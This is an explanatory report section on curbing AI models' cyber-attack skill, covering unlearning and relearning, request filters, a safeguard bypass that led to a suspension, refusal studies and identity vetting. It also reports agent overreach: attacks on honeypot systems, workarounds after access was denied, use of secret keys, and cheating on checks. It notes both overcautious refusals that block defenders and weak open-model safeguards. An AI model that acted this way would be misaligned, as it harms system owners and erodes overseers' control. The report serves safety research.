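An unlearned model can regain security skill even when nobody is trying to restore it. RMU lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP-Cyber score from 57.6% to 27.5%, but the score rose to 40.6% after Jin and colleagues gave the model 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on instructions and answers). The same fine-tuning slightly lowered the original model's score, so it probably taught the model little about security. More likely, the knowledge had remained in the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*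 (2026) describes this as a general problem: researchers usually check an unlearned model's outputs, while attacks keep showing that its weights retain the knowledge.

### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues tried to control where a model stores its knowledge as it trains. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network. Text on the unwanted subject can change only that part. When the model trains on text labelled as harmless, the developer switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can change any part of the network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

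This method copes better with labelling mistakes than filtering does, because once the reserved part of the model has specialised, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. In the test with half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues' version of the method left the model as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. The model still kept a lot of knowledge of the removed subjects under either method.

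Shilov and colleagues also tested relearning, but only for biology and on a small model trained on Wikipedia. After their method was applied, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain normal performance. That is about the same as after strict filtering, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Their method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

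Both of those teams had to train a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues instead worked on finished models of a type known as mixture-of-experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, has four steps:

1. Add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that security text uses much more than general text does, and weaken the originals.
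2. Train on both kinds of text, letting security text change only the new experts and general text only the old ones. The router learns to send each kind to its own experts.
3. Delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.
4. Put the new experts back during fine-tuning, so that they absorb any security content, and delete them again before release.

The table gives WMDP-Cyber scores for the three models. The last column shows the scores after Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model without putting the new experts back.

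| Model | Original | RMU, before and after fine-tuning | REX, before and after fine-tuning | REX, fine-tuned without the new experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 57.6% | 27.5%, then 40.6% | 28.2%, then 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Intern-S2 | 58.9% | 35.7%, then 51.2% | 26.3%, then 29.8% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 50.8% | 26.8%, then 35.7% | 29.4%, then 34.0% | 35.7% |

REX looks much more durable than RMU when the developer does the fine-tuning. But someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the deleted experts, so the last column is a better guide to what would happen if they fine-tuned it. Scores in that column rose by 6 to 10 points, and on Gemma 4 REX did no better than RMU. This was ordinary fine-tuning, and someone trying to restore the knowledge would presumably recover more of it.

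Deleting the experts accounted for less of the drop in scores than one might expect. Before the round of RMU, it had only lowered Gemma 4 from 50.8% to 48.1% and Qwen3.5 from 57.6% to 43.2%. The biology results were stronger, perhaps because the researchers had far more biology text to train the new experts on.

### The attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic made the only publicly known attempt to selectively reduce security skill in a leading product. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security capabilities. In the announcement, Anthropic did not describe the method or say how well it had worked.

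The table compares Opus 4.7 with its predecessor. The first three rows come from gentic.news' *Anthropic Opus 4.7*. The last comes from a statement that Anthropic quoted at the launch, by the head of Cursor, which makes a code editor. In the SWE-bench tests, an agent fixes problems that people reported in real software projects.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (security) | 73.8% | 73.1% | −0.7 |
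| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 80.8% | 87.6% | +6.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 53.4% | 64.3% | +10.9 |
| CursorBench (coding) | 58% | 70% | +12 |

Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at coding but no better at triggering old security flaws. Its 0.7-point drop on CyberGym could easily be chance. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, likewise described the two models' security skill as similar.

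Coding and security scores usually rise together, so one would expect a flat security score if Anthropic had prevented a gain in security skill. Preventing a gain is a weaker result than removing a skill the model already had. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the effort to reduce its security skill, and Anthropic has published no such comparison.

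Opus 4.7's flat score may instead reflect less effort on the test, a doubt that also applies to Opus 5's scores. A single test is weak evidence in any case, as Sonnet 5's unexplained drop on CyberGym showed, and this one provides little information about authorisation gaps or full attacks. No one has published an attempt to restore the skill with further training, so the model may still have the ability without showing it.

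### Rebuilding the skill from what remains

The main objection to all these methods is that removing facts from a model doesn't remove its ability to work things out. The agent compiling the sales report found the gap in the file server with ordinary debugging skills, which it would still have if a developer deleted everything it had learned about authorisation gaps. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with wanted ones.

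An agent can also look up facts it is missing. One with a web browser can read a public guide to common vulnerabilities during a task, and a person who wants to misuse an agent can paste the guide into the request. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model. A company can prevent this by keeping the weights private, but it can't stop the model from reasoning about the code it is given.

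WMDP-Cyber is badly suited to testing this objection. Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to turn its knowledge into a weapon. More importantly here, a model could fail a quiz about attack tools and still find the missing check in an unfamiliar program. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", recommends testing both for recall of the removed text and for skills the model derived from it. It also recommends trying to recover those skills and comparing the result with a model that never trained on the text. For security, that would mean giving an unlearned agent new code to search, with tools and plenty of time.

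The objection is weaker for exploitation. Attacks on well-protected software use techniques that specialists developed over many years, and an agent that had to reinvent each of them would be slower and fail more often. Bajaj and colleagues' agent, for example, needed a human expert's help to get past a protection in Linux. Opus 5, which Anthropic did not specifically train for security tasks, came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well short at exploiting them. Removing specialist knowledge might therefore weaken an agent's most sophisticated attacks even if it kept finding flaws.

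That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Opus 5 lacked practice, which is different from lacking knowledge, and none of these removal experiments included a test such as ExploitBench. The reply also doesn't cover authorisation gaps, which can be exploited without such knowledge.

### What defenders would lose

Removing knowledge of attacks is likely to make an agent worse at writing secure code, because models already know too little about how attacks work. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, reports that models can often name a security rule but are less reliable at explaining why breaking it creates a vulnerability. Choosing the right fix depends on understanding why. A model that knows it should check a user's input, but not what makes a particular command dangerous, may add the wrong check or change the wrong part of the program.

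Removing insecure code from the training data may not make a model's own code safe enough to make up for the lost security skill. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) compared two small models, one trained on ordinary code and one on the same code with the insecure examples removed. The second wrote only marginally safer code. This is weak evidence, because neither model wrote working code very often.

Li and colleagues accept that unlearning security knowledge could harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving approved users the original model. Deletable parts make this cheaper, because one training run produces both a full version and a restricted one. Roland and colleagues obtained five versions for about a fifth of what filtering would have cost. However, even the full version can lose some security knowledge. Jin and colleagues' full version of Qwen3.5 scored 50.3% on WMDP-Cyber,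 compared with 55.3% for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

Approved access would help professional security teams, but most people who need secure code are not security professionals. A programmer building an invoice site would probably use the restricted version, which would be less likely to tell her that she had forgotten to check whether a user is allowed to see the invoice they request.

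## Blocking security requests while leaving the ability in place

A developer can instead leave a model's security skill intact and limit who can use it. The programmer building the invoice site and a professional tester trying to break into it would use the same model, but only the tester, after proving who she is, would get help with an attack. The developer doesn't have to change the weights, so the model's coding skill doesn't suffer and the limits can be adjusted without retraining. This approach is difficult because a defender and an attacker may send identical requests.

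### A filter in two stages

Anthropic's filter for Opus 5 has two stages. As the model reads a request, it produces the internal lists of numbers that unlearning methods try to scramble. A small program called a probe checks those numbers in all traffic for signs of security misuse. If the probe raises a flag, a second language model reads the conversation, and Anthropic combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block it.

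The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the list is (3, 4) and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and a probe with a threshold of 0.6 would raise a flag. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the sum still takes very little computation compared with running the model, so a company can probe every request. Running a second language model on every request would take far more computation.

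According to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the filter checks the user's messages as well as the files, memory, search results and tool outputs that the model reads, and any of these can trigger it. An attack may only become visible many steps into a task, so a filter that checked only the opening request would miss a lot. But an agent doing harmless work could also trigger the filter by opening an old vulnerability report.

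Anthropic's own apps send blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 by default, and customers who build on the stronger model can choose to do the same. A user whose harmless request is blocked therefore loses only the difference in ability between the two models. Attackers get no more help than Opus 4.8 would already have given them, and it has its own safeguards.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people if attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million sessions are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 harmful sessions and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct.

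Adding a second model to check the first one's flags helps a lot. If the second model confirms 95% of the true flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones, the filter blocks about 900 harmful sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of its blocks are correct. But it misses about 100 harmful sessions instead of 50. Two models trained on similar examples would probably share some mistakes, so the improvement in practice would be smaller than in this invented case.

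A developer can catch more attacks by lowering the threshold, but this also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic does this deliberately and calls the extra blocked requests a safety margin. It made the margin for Claude Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards, which also cover some subjects other than security, were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the true figure was 4% and one session in a thousand was harmful, at least 39 of every 40 flagged sessions were harmless.

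### Four tiers of security work

When it restored Fable 5 after a suspension that summer, Anthropic published the categories that it trains its filter to tell apart.

| Tier | Examples | What Fable 5's filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Aims to block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Aims to block it until Anthropic can better restrict it to trusted users |
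| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allows many requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to incidents, analysing malware | Aims to allow everything, with some false alarms |

Anthropic puts malware in the top tier because malware helps attackers far more than defenders. It acknowledges that professionals do the same things as attackers in the high-risk tier every day. Legitimate and harmful work there differ, it says, in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, but a filter that reads a conversation can't establish either.

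On the invoice site, the tiers divide what a programmer would consider one job. Adding a permission check that someone has reported missing is benign. Searching for missing checks is dual use, and its risk level depends on how hard they are to find. Trying to open another customer's invoice to test the check could count as penetration testing.

The boundary between the two dual-use tiers moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a user had tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the failure as severe. It would rate the same failure at zero today, since every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure harm, but it means Anthropic has less reason to block requests to find a flaw once a freely available model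 can find it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A request near one of these boundaries led to a government order in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the models' release. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

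Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin and obtained routine defensive work.

Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the failure as minor, although its comparison with weaker models is the right test. It also says CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

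South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that the suspension had raised doubts about the reliability of American AI services and given Chinese rivals an opening. A developer that expects a government to react this way when its safeguards miss a borderline request has good reason to block more requests, even if that means blocking more harmless ones.

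### Source code and compiled programs

On 24 July, Anthropic loosened its restrictions. Opus 5 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but its filter still blocks searches of compiled programs. Programmers write source code in a form people can read. A compiler turns it into machine instructions, and many companies give their customers only those instructions. Someone who has the source code is therefore more likely to be responsible for the program than someone who has only the compiled version.

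The rule sorts users by their access, which is a rough guide to their intent. It works fairly well for a private website. The owner of the invoice site can give the model the site's source code and ask for a review. An outsider normally has neither the source code nor the compiled program and would have to test the live site, which the filter treats as penetration testing.

The rule works badly for open-source software, because anyone can read the source code. An attacker could paste in the same file as a maintainer and ask the same question. Some of the most serious attacks in the tests described earlier were on open-source programs: the Firefox browser, the core of Linux and Chrome's V8 engine. The rule also gets in the way of some defenders. A hospital that wants to check a supplier's software before installing it may have only the compiled version. Anthropic accepts that some people have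 innocent reasons for searching compiled software for flaws, but it still blocks those searches.

The filter also has to distinguish between requests about the same compiled program. Analysing malware is in the benign tier, and malware usually arrives compiled. The filter should allow an analyst to ask what a suspicious program does but block a request to find its vulnerabilities, even though both tasks start with reading the same instructions.

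Anthropic accepts the misuse of source-code searches because it believes defenders gain more than attackers when people find and report flaws. It still blocks Opus 5 from generating exploits, though the model was already weaker than Mythos 5 at this. Mowshowitz says Anthropic could use a lighter filter because it had left security tasks out of the model's training.

### What the filters cost and how well they hold

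Anthropic expects Opus 5's filter to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It has not said how much of the reduction comes from allowing searches of source code for flaws and how much from making fewer mistakes. Opus 5's filter blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's in samples of real traffic, and caught nearly as many harmful examples in a separate set. The second result depends on Anthropic's definition of harm, because the filter now allows searches of open-source code by design, even when an attacker makes them.

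Filters also affect ordinary coding tests. Opus 5 had the best score on Frontier-Bench. In a footnote to the results, Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 took over whenever the filter blocked Opus 5 or Fable 5, so some published scores may reflect the work of two models. The footnote doesn't give the number of blocked requests, which would help show how often security filters interrupt normal programming.

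Professional defenders have complained more loudly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, complained that a model had refused to help it during a live security incident. A mistaken refusal does much more harm then than during routine coding, because the intruder may still be inside the system while the defender rewords a request.

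In tests so far, the filters have held up well against deliberate attempts to trick them. Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to a protected model, told it when the filter had blocked a request, and let it go back and try again. A program checked whether each attack had worked, and the success rate was very low for both Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic also hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan, a security start-up, made 150 automated attempts at each task without success.

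These results are encouraging, but a criminal group or a government could put in far more than a hundred hours over several months. Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

### When the model itself refuses

Developers use filters outside the model, and they also train the model itself to decline harmful requests. The training is much less consistent than the filters. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested it with web pages connected with government, healthcare, power and transport. The pages had flaws that included the kind of authorisation gap found on the invoice site. The paper argues that an agent should always refuse to attack real systems in those four fields.

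In the simpler test, the pages were obvious dummies bearing the name of a real organisation, so helping would have harmed nobody. Six of the eight models refused between 70% and 100% of requests. In the realistic test, the researchers placed detailed versions of the pages inside the real organisations' websites, and six of the eight models refused no more than 5% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request in the simpler test and none in the realistic one, which is the reverse of what its developer would want.

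Jones and colleagues conclude that agents decide whether to refuse based on the surface of a request instead of checking what the target is. They wanted agents to check the target first and then refuse if it was real critical infrastructure, which agents did in 18 of 800 runs. GPT-5.2 refused most often, 62% of the time, but usually without checking the target.

The study also separates willingness from skill by defining an agent's usefulness to a security team as U = P × (1 − R), where P is the share of practice flaws it can exploit and R is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of requests and scored 74%, which implies that it could exploit about 85% of the flaws (0.74 ÷ 0.87). Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% and scored 13%, which implies that it could exploit about 87% (0.13 ÷ 0.15). The two models were about equally skilled, and nearly all of the difference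 in their scores came from refusals.

These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and some newer ones refuse far more. But an agent still can't reliably verify authorisation, which Jones and colleagues identify as the deeper problem. Its refusals stop nobody if it accepts every user's claim to be a security engineer at the company in question, but rejecting all such claims would make it useless to real security engineers.

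### Checking the person instead of the request

Developers' answer has been to check identity outside the conversation. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming suspected flaws. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters and the maintainers of open-source software, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
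- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and building exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. They need evidence such as professional certifications or public research. The target for a decision is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

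Some activities remain off limits at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. A security firm needs separate approval before using the model on behalf of clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products whose customers can prompt the model themselves.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels of the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the external filters. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised security work. OpenAI measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

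| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the external filters barely changed the results, because Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests. Yet Sol is a very capable attacker. It outscored GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench within the standard turn limit, and on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber was ahead on ExploitGym and on a test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. Sol completes 2% of the same requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95% of, although their skill is broadly similar, so a refusal rate is a very poor measure of what a model can do.

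The gap between Sol's refusals and its ExploitBench score also means its refusals depend on how a task looks. OpenAI chose requests that sound like attacks. A benchmark that requires the same skill in a different setting can get a different response, much as the realistic websites did in Jones and colleagues' study.

Vetting checks who users are, which is easier than judging what they intend, but it leaves gaps. An approved tester could attack a system she has no permission to touch, or a thief could take over her account. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but that is only a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI also require stronger account security from members, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September.

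Vetting also doesn't prevent overreach, and may make the problem worse. When an honest tester uses a less restricted agent, fewer safeguards stop it from acting on systems she didn't mean to test. OpenAI acknowledges that less restricted models carry added risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to run them in isolated environments, specify which systems are in scope, and review actions that need extra permissions.

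### Models that anyone can download

Filters and vetting work only while the developer controls access to the model. When a developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, where no company can filter their requests or close their accounts. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the strongest test of this problem so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, cites a September assessment in which CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

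Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

That practice is relevant to the dispute over where security skill comes from. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, calls the skill "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from later training. It scored 50% higher than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's private coding test and more than twice as high on exploitation tests. Practice on security tasks may explain why exploitation improved more than coding, as Millidge would predict. But Z.ai expanded coding and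 security training at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 performed close to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted access to five months earlier because of its hacking skill. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

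GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours restricted access, so independent evidence from the security company Irregular is useful. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

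GLM-5.3's score on a test of finding flaws planted in open-source code may overstate its skill with unfamiliar code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model also repeatedly disobeyed Irregular's instruction not to reproduce code from memory, and used the remembered code to reach the right answer.

Weak safeguards are common among open models. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". When CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out attacks.

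Better refusals would not have solved the problem for long. Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of GLM-5.3 to refuse much less, and it could still do most of its normal tasks. Refusals are evidently far easier to separate from general usefulness than security skill is, and anyone with the weights can try to remove them. Removing the security skill before release would last longer, if a developer could do it without ruining the model's ability to program.

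### Rationing a skill that defenders need

GLM-5.3 strengthens the argument that filters mostly burden people who follow the rules. A criminal whose request is refused can switch to an open model, while a hospital's security team may have to use whichever model its employer has approved. Access matters a great deal to defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations Anthropic trusted with Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. They also accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3.

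An article in Lawfare takes this argument further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It urges governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It therefore recommends that they spend less effort on guardrails and export bans, and more on strengthening the systems that attackers will target.

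That time had not arrived when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Mythos 5 had already produced more than two and a half times as many full exploits as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Filters and vetting still kept the strongest ability to attack away from most people who would misuse it. AISI, the British institute, treats the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act.

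The value of that delay depends on how quickly organisations fix their software. Five months is plenty for a company that installs security updates within a week, but does little for one still running a program its supplier stopped updating years ago.

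## Training agents to stay within what they are authorised to do

Filters and identity checks do little to prevent overreach, because overreach begins with an honest request, such as the one for the sales report. Developers are therefore trying to train agents that remain skilled at finding flaws but do not exploit them without permission.

Training an agent to stay within its authorisation ought to be easier than removing its ability to find security flaws, because a developer can penalise it for exploiting a flaw without weakening the debugging skills it used to find the flaw. The likely drawback is that the agent becomes less persistent. If it learned to give up at every "access denied" message, it would respect all permissions but finish very little work.

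### Tests with a tempting gap

A tester can measure an agent's disposition by giving it a legitimate task, placing a tempting security gap nearby and counting how often the agent exploits it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test based on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and hid a second copy of the prize for solving them in the surrounding test system, which the agent had no permission to attack. Security specialists call this kind of planted target a honeypot. One honeypot was an internal software registry with an authorisation gap that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Breaking into a honeypot took about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems.

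At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a honeypot in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed honestly even though a shortcut was available.

A low score on such a test doesn't always mean that an agent is inclined to stay within its limits, because it can't use a gap it never notices. Suppose one agent notices the gap in 90% of runs and uses it in a tenth of those, while another notices it in 9% of runs and uses it every time. Both score 9%, but the second will become much more dangerous as its skills improve. Astra's zero probably doesn't come from a lack of skill, since OpenAI rates the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and the less capable Sol attacked the honeypots often.

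OpenAI ran several other tests of restraint, all without the external safeguards that it normally puts around its models.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Attacking a system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked commands | Retrying or getting round a refusal from a second model that reviews risky commands | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Looking for a way past an access error or similar restriction | 64% | 19% |
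| Office work | Causing harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office work, with rules on when to ask the user | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI wrote the tests of blocked commands and warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. OpenAI says it did not build honeypots into the training, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they occurred in other tasks. If so, Astra learned restraint that carries over to new situations. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so this restraint didn't require a weaker model.

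The warnings test is the closest to the sales report, and Astra still failed it in 19% of runs. That is a high rate for an agent that has just met a restriction, although most of the test's situations were low-stakes and users often want an agent to persist.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had Astra and Sol each write a new ending, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor then looked for severe misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

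In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user wanted some fake accounts in a test workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal method, so it added the accounts directly to the database. In another, the user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Astra's overall record was better than Sol's, but it searched for credentials more often.

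### More skill and less overreach

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work, is a harder test of whether a model can be both skilled and restrained. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI released it in November 2026 to a limited number of vetted customers. According to OpenAI, it outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse, and it found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox.

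According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber's rate of out-of-scope actions was 0.07%, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and zero for Astra. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 80 between the two Cyber models while security skill rose, which suggests that skill and overreach don't always go together.

The baseline, GPT-5.6-Cyber, makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it might otherwise, because OpenAI built it on Sol, which did badly in the honeypot test, and then trained it to refuse fewer risky requests. GPT-6 Cyber's training also included a simulation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a good score on a similar test may partly reflect that practice. Astra's zero is better evidence of restraint in unfamiliar situations.

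Newer models don't automatically have better dispositions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though it said the rates were low for both.

Comparisons between companies also suggest that training matters more than ability. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a tracker that measures how often agents cheat by passing a task's check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

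Some of the strongest models on this tracker cheat least, which suggests that skill at finding loopholes isn't enough to make an agent use them. But strong models may cheat less partly because they can often do the task honestly. The honeypot test is less open to this objection, since Astra could hardly ever solve the problems honestly. Cheating on a check also differs from entering somebody else's system, though in both cases the agent takes a shortcut instead of admitting failure.

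*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines cheating in AISI's own security tests, including attacks on systems that are not the target. Every model tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently try more or less often. AISI concluded that the way a developer trains a model has a large effect on cheating, alongside the model's ability.

### When the instructions leave the limits unclear

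An agent can stay within its authority only if it knows the limits. Qu and colleagues tested this with pairs of harmless coding tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt included this statement, but did so 17.1% of the time when it was left out. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every underlying model they compared across agents.

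Qu and colleagues think the agents were matching the wording of the statement instead of working out the limits from the task. A more generous reading is that the agents followed clear instructions well and guessed badly without them. Either way, a test that spells out the limits will make agents look safer than they are with ordinary users, who seldom state them. The sales manager, for example, wouldn't think to tell the agent not to fetch files by number.

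*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate from 10,000 runs, with agents overreaching in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Its method searches for scenarios that bring out this behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday work. In one scenario, the user asked the agent only to move an old database to a new format, and all four combinations of agent and model exposed the passwords or keys of a live system. *SNARE* notes that the usual coding benchmarks count such a run as a success if the agent completes the main task.

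The software around the model also affects how much an agent overreaches. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review that covers Qu and colleagues' study, notes that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's coding tool overreached substantially more than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. But asking helps only if the user considers the answer. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who says yes that often could easily miss a bad one.

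Security engineers have an old rule for unclear cases, called least privilege, which is to use only the access that the job needs. Agents often don't follow it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a higher-access tool in over 30% of cases, although a more limited one would have been enough.

Sometimes there is no single right choice for the agent to learn. Suppose a task needs a user's calendar, and the agent can request access to either calendars and contacts or calendars and files. Each option includes something unnecessary, and neither is simply smaller than the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found no unique smallest set of permissions for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach data in Microsoft's office software, compared with 3.2%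 for Google's equivalent. Ranking permissions by risk doesn't always settle the matter, since Microsoft assigns the same risk level to one permission that opens 11 functions and another that opens 355. A developer can penalise an agent for ignoring a clear limit, but in cases like these somebody must first decide what the limit is.

### The incidents of July 2026

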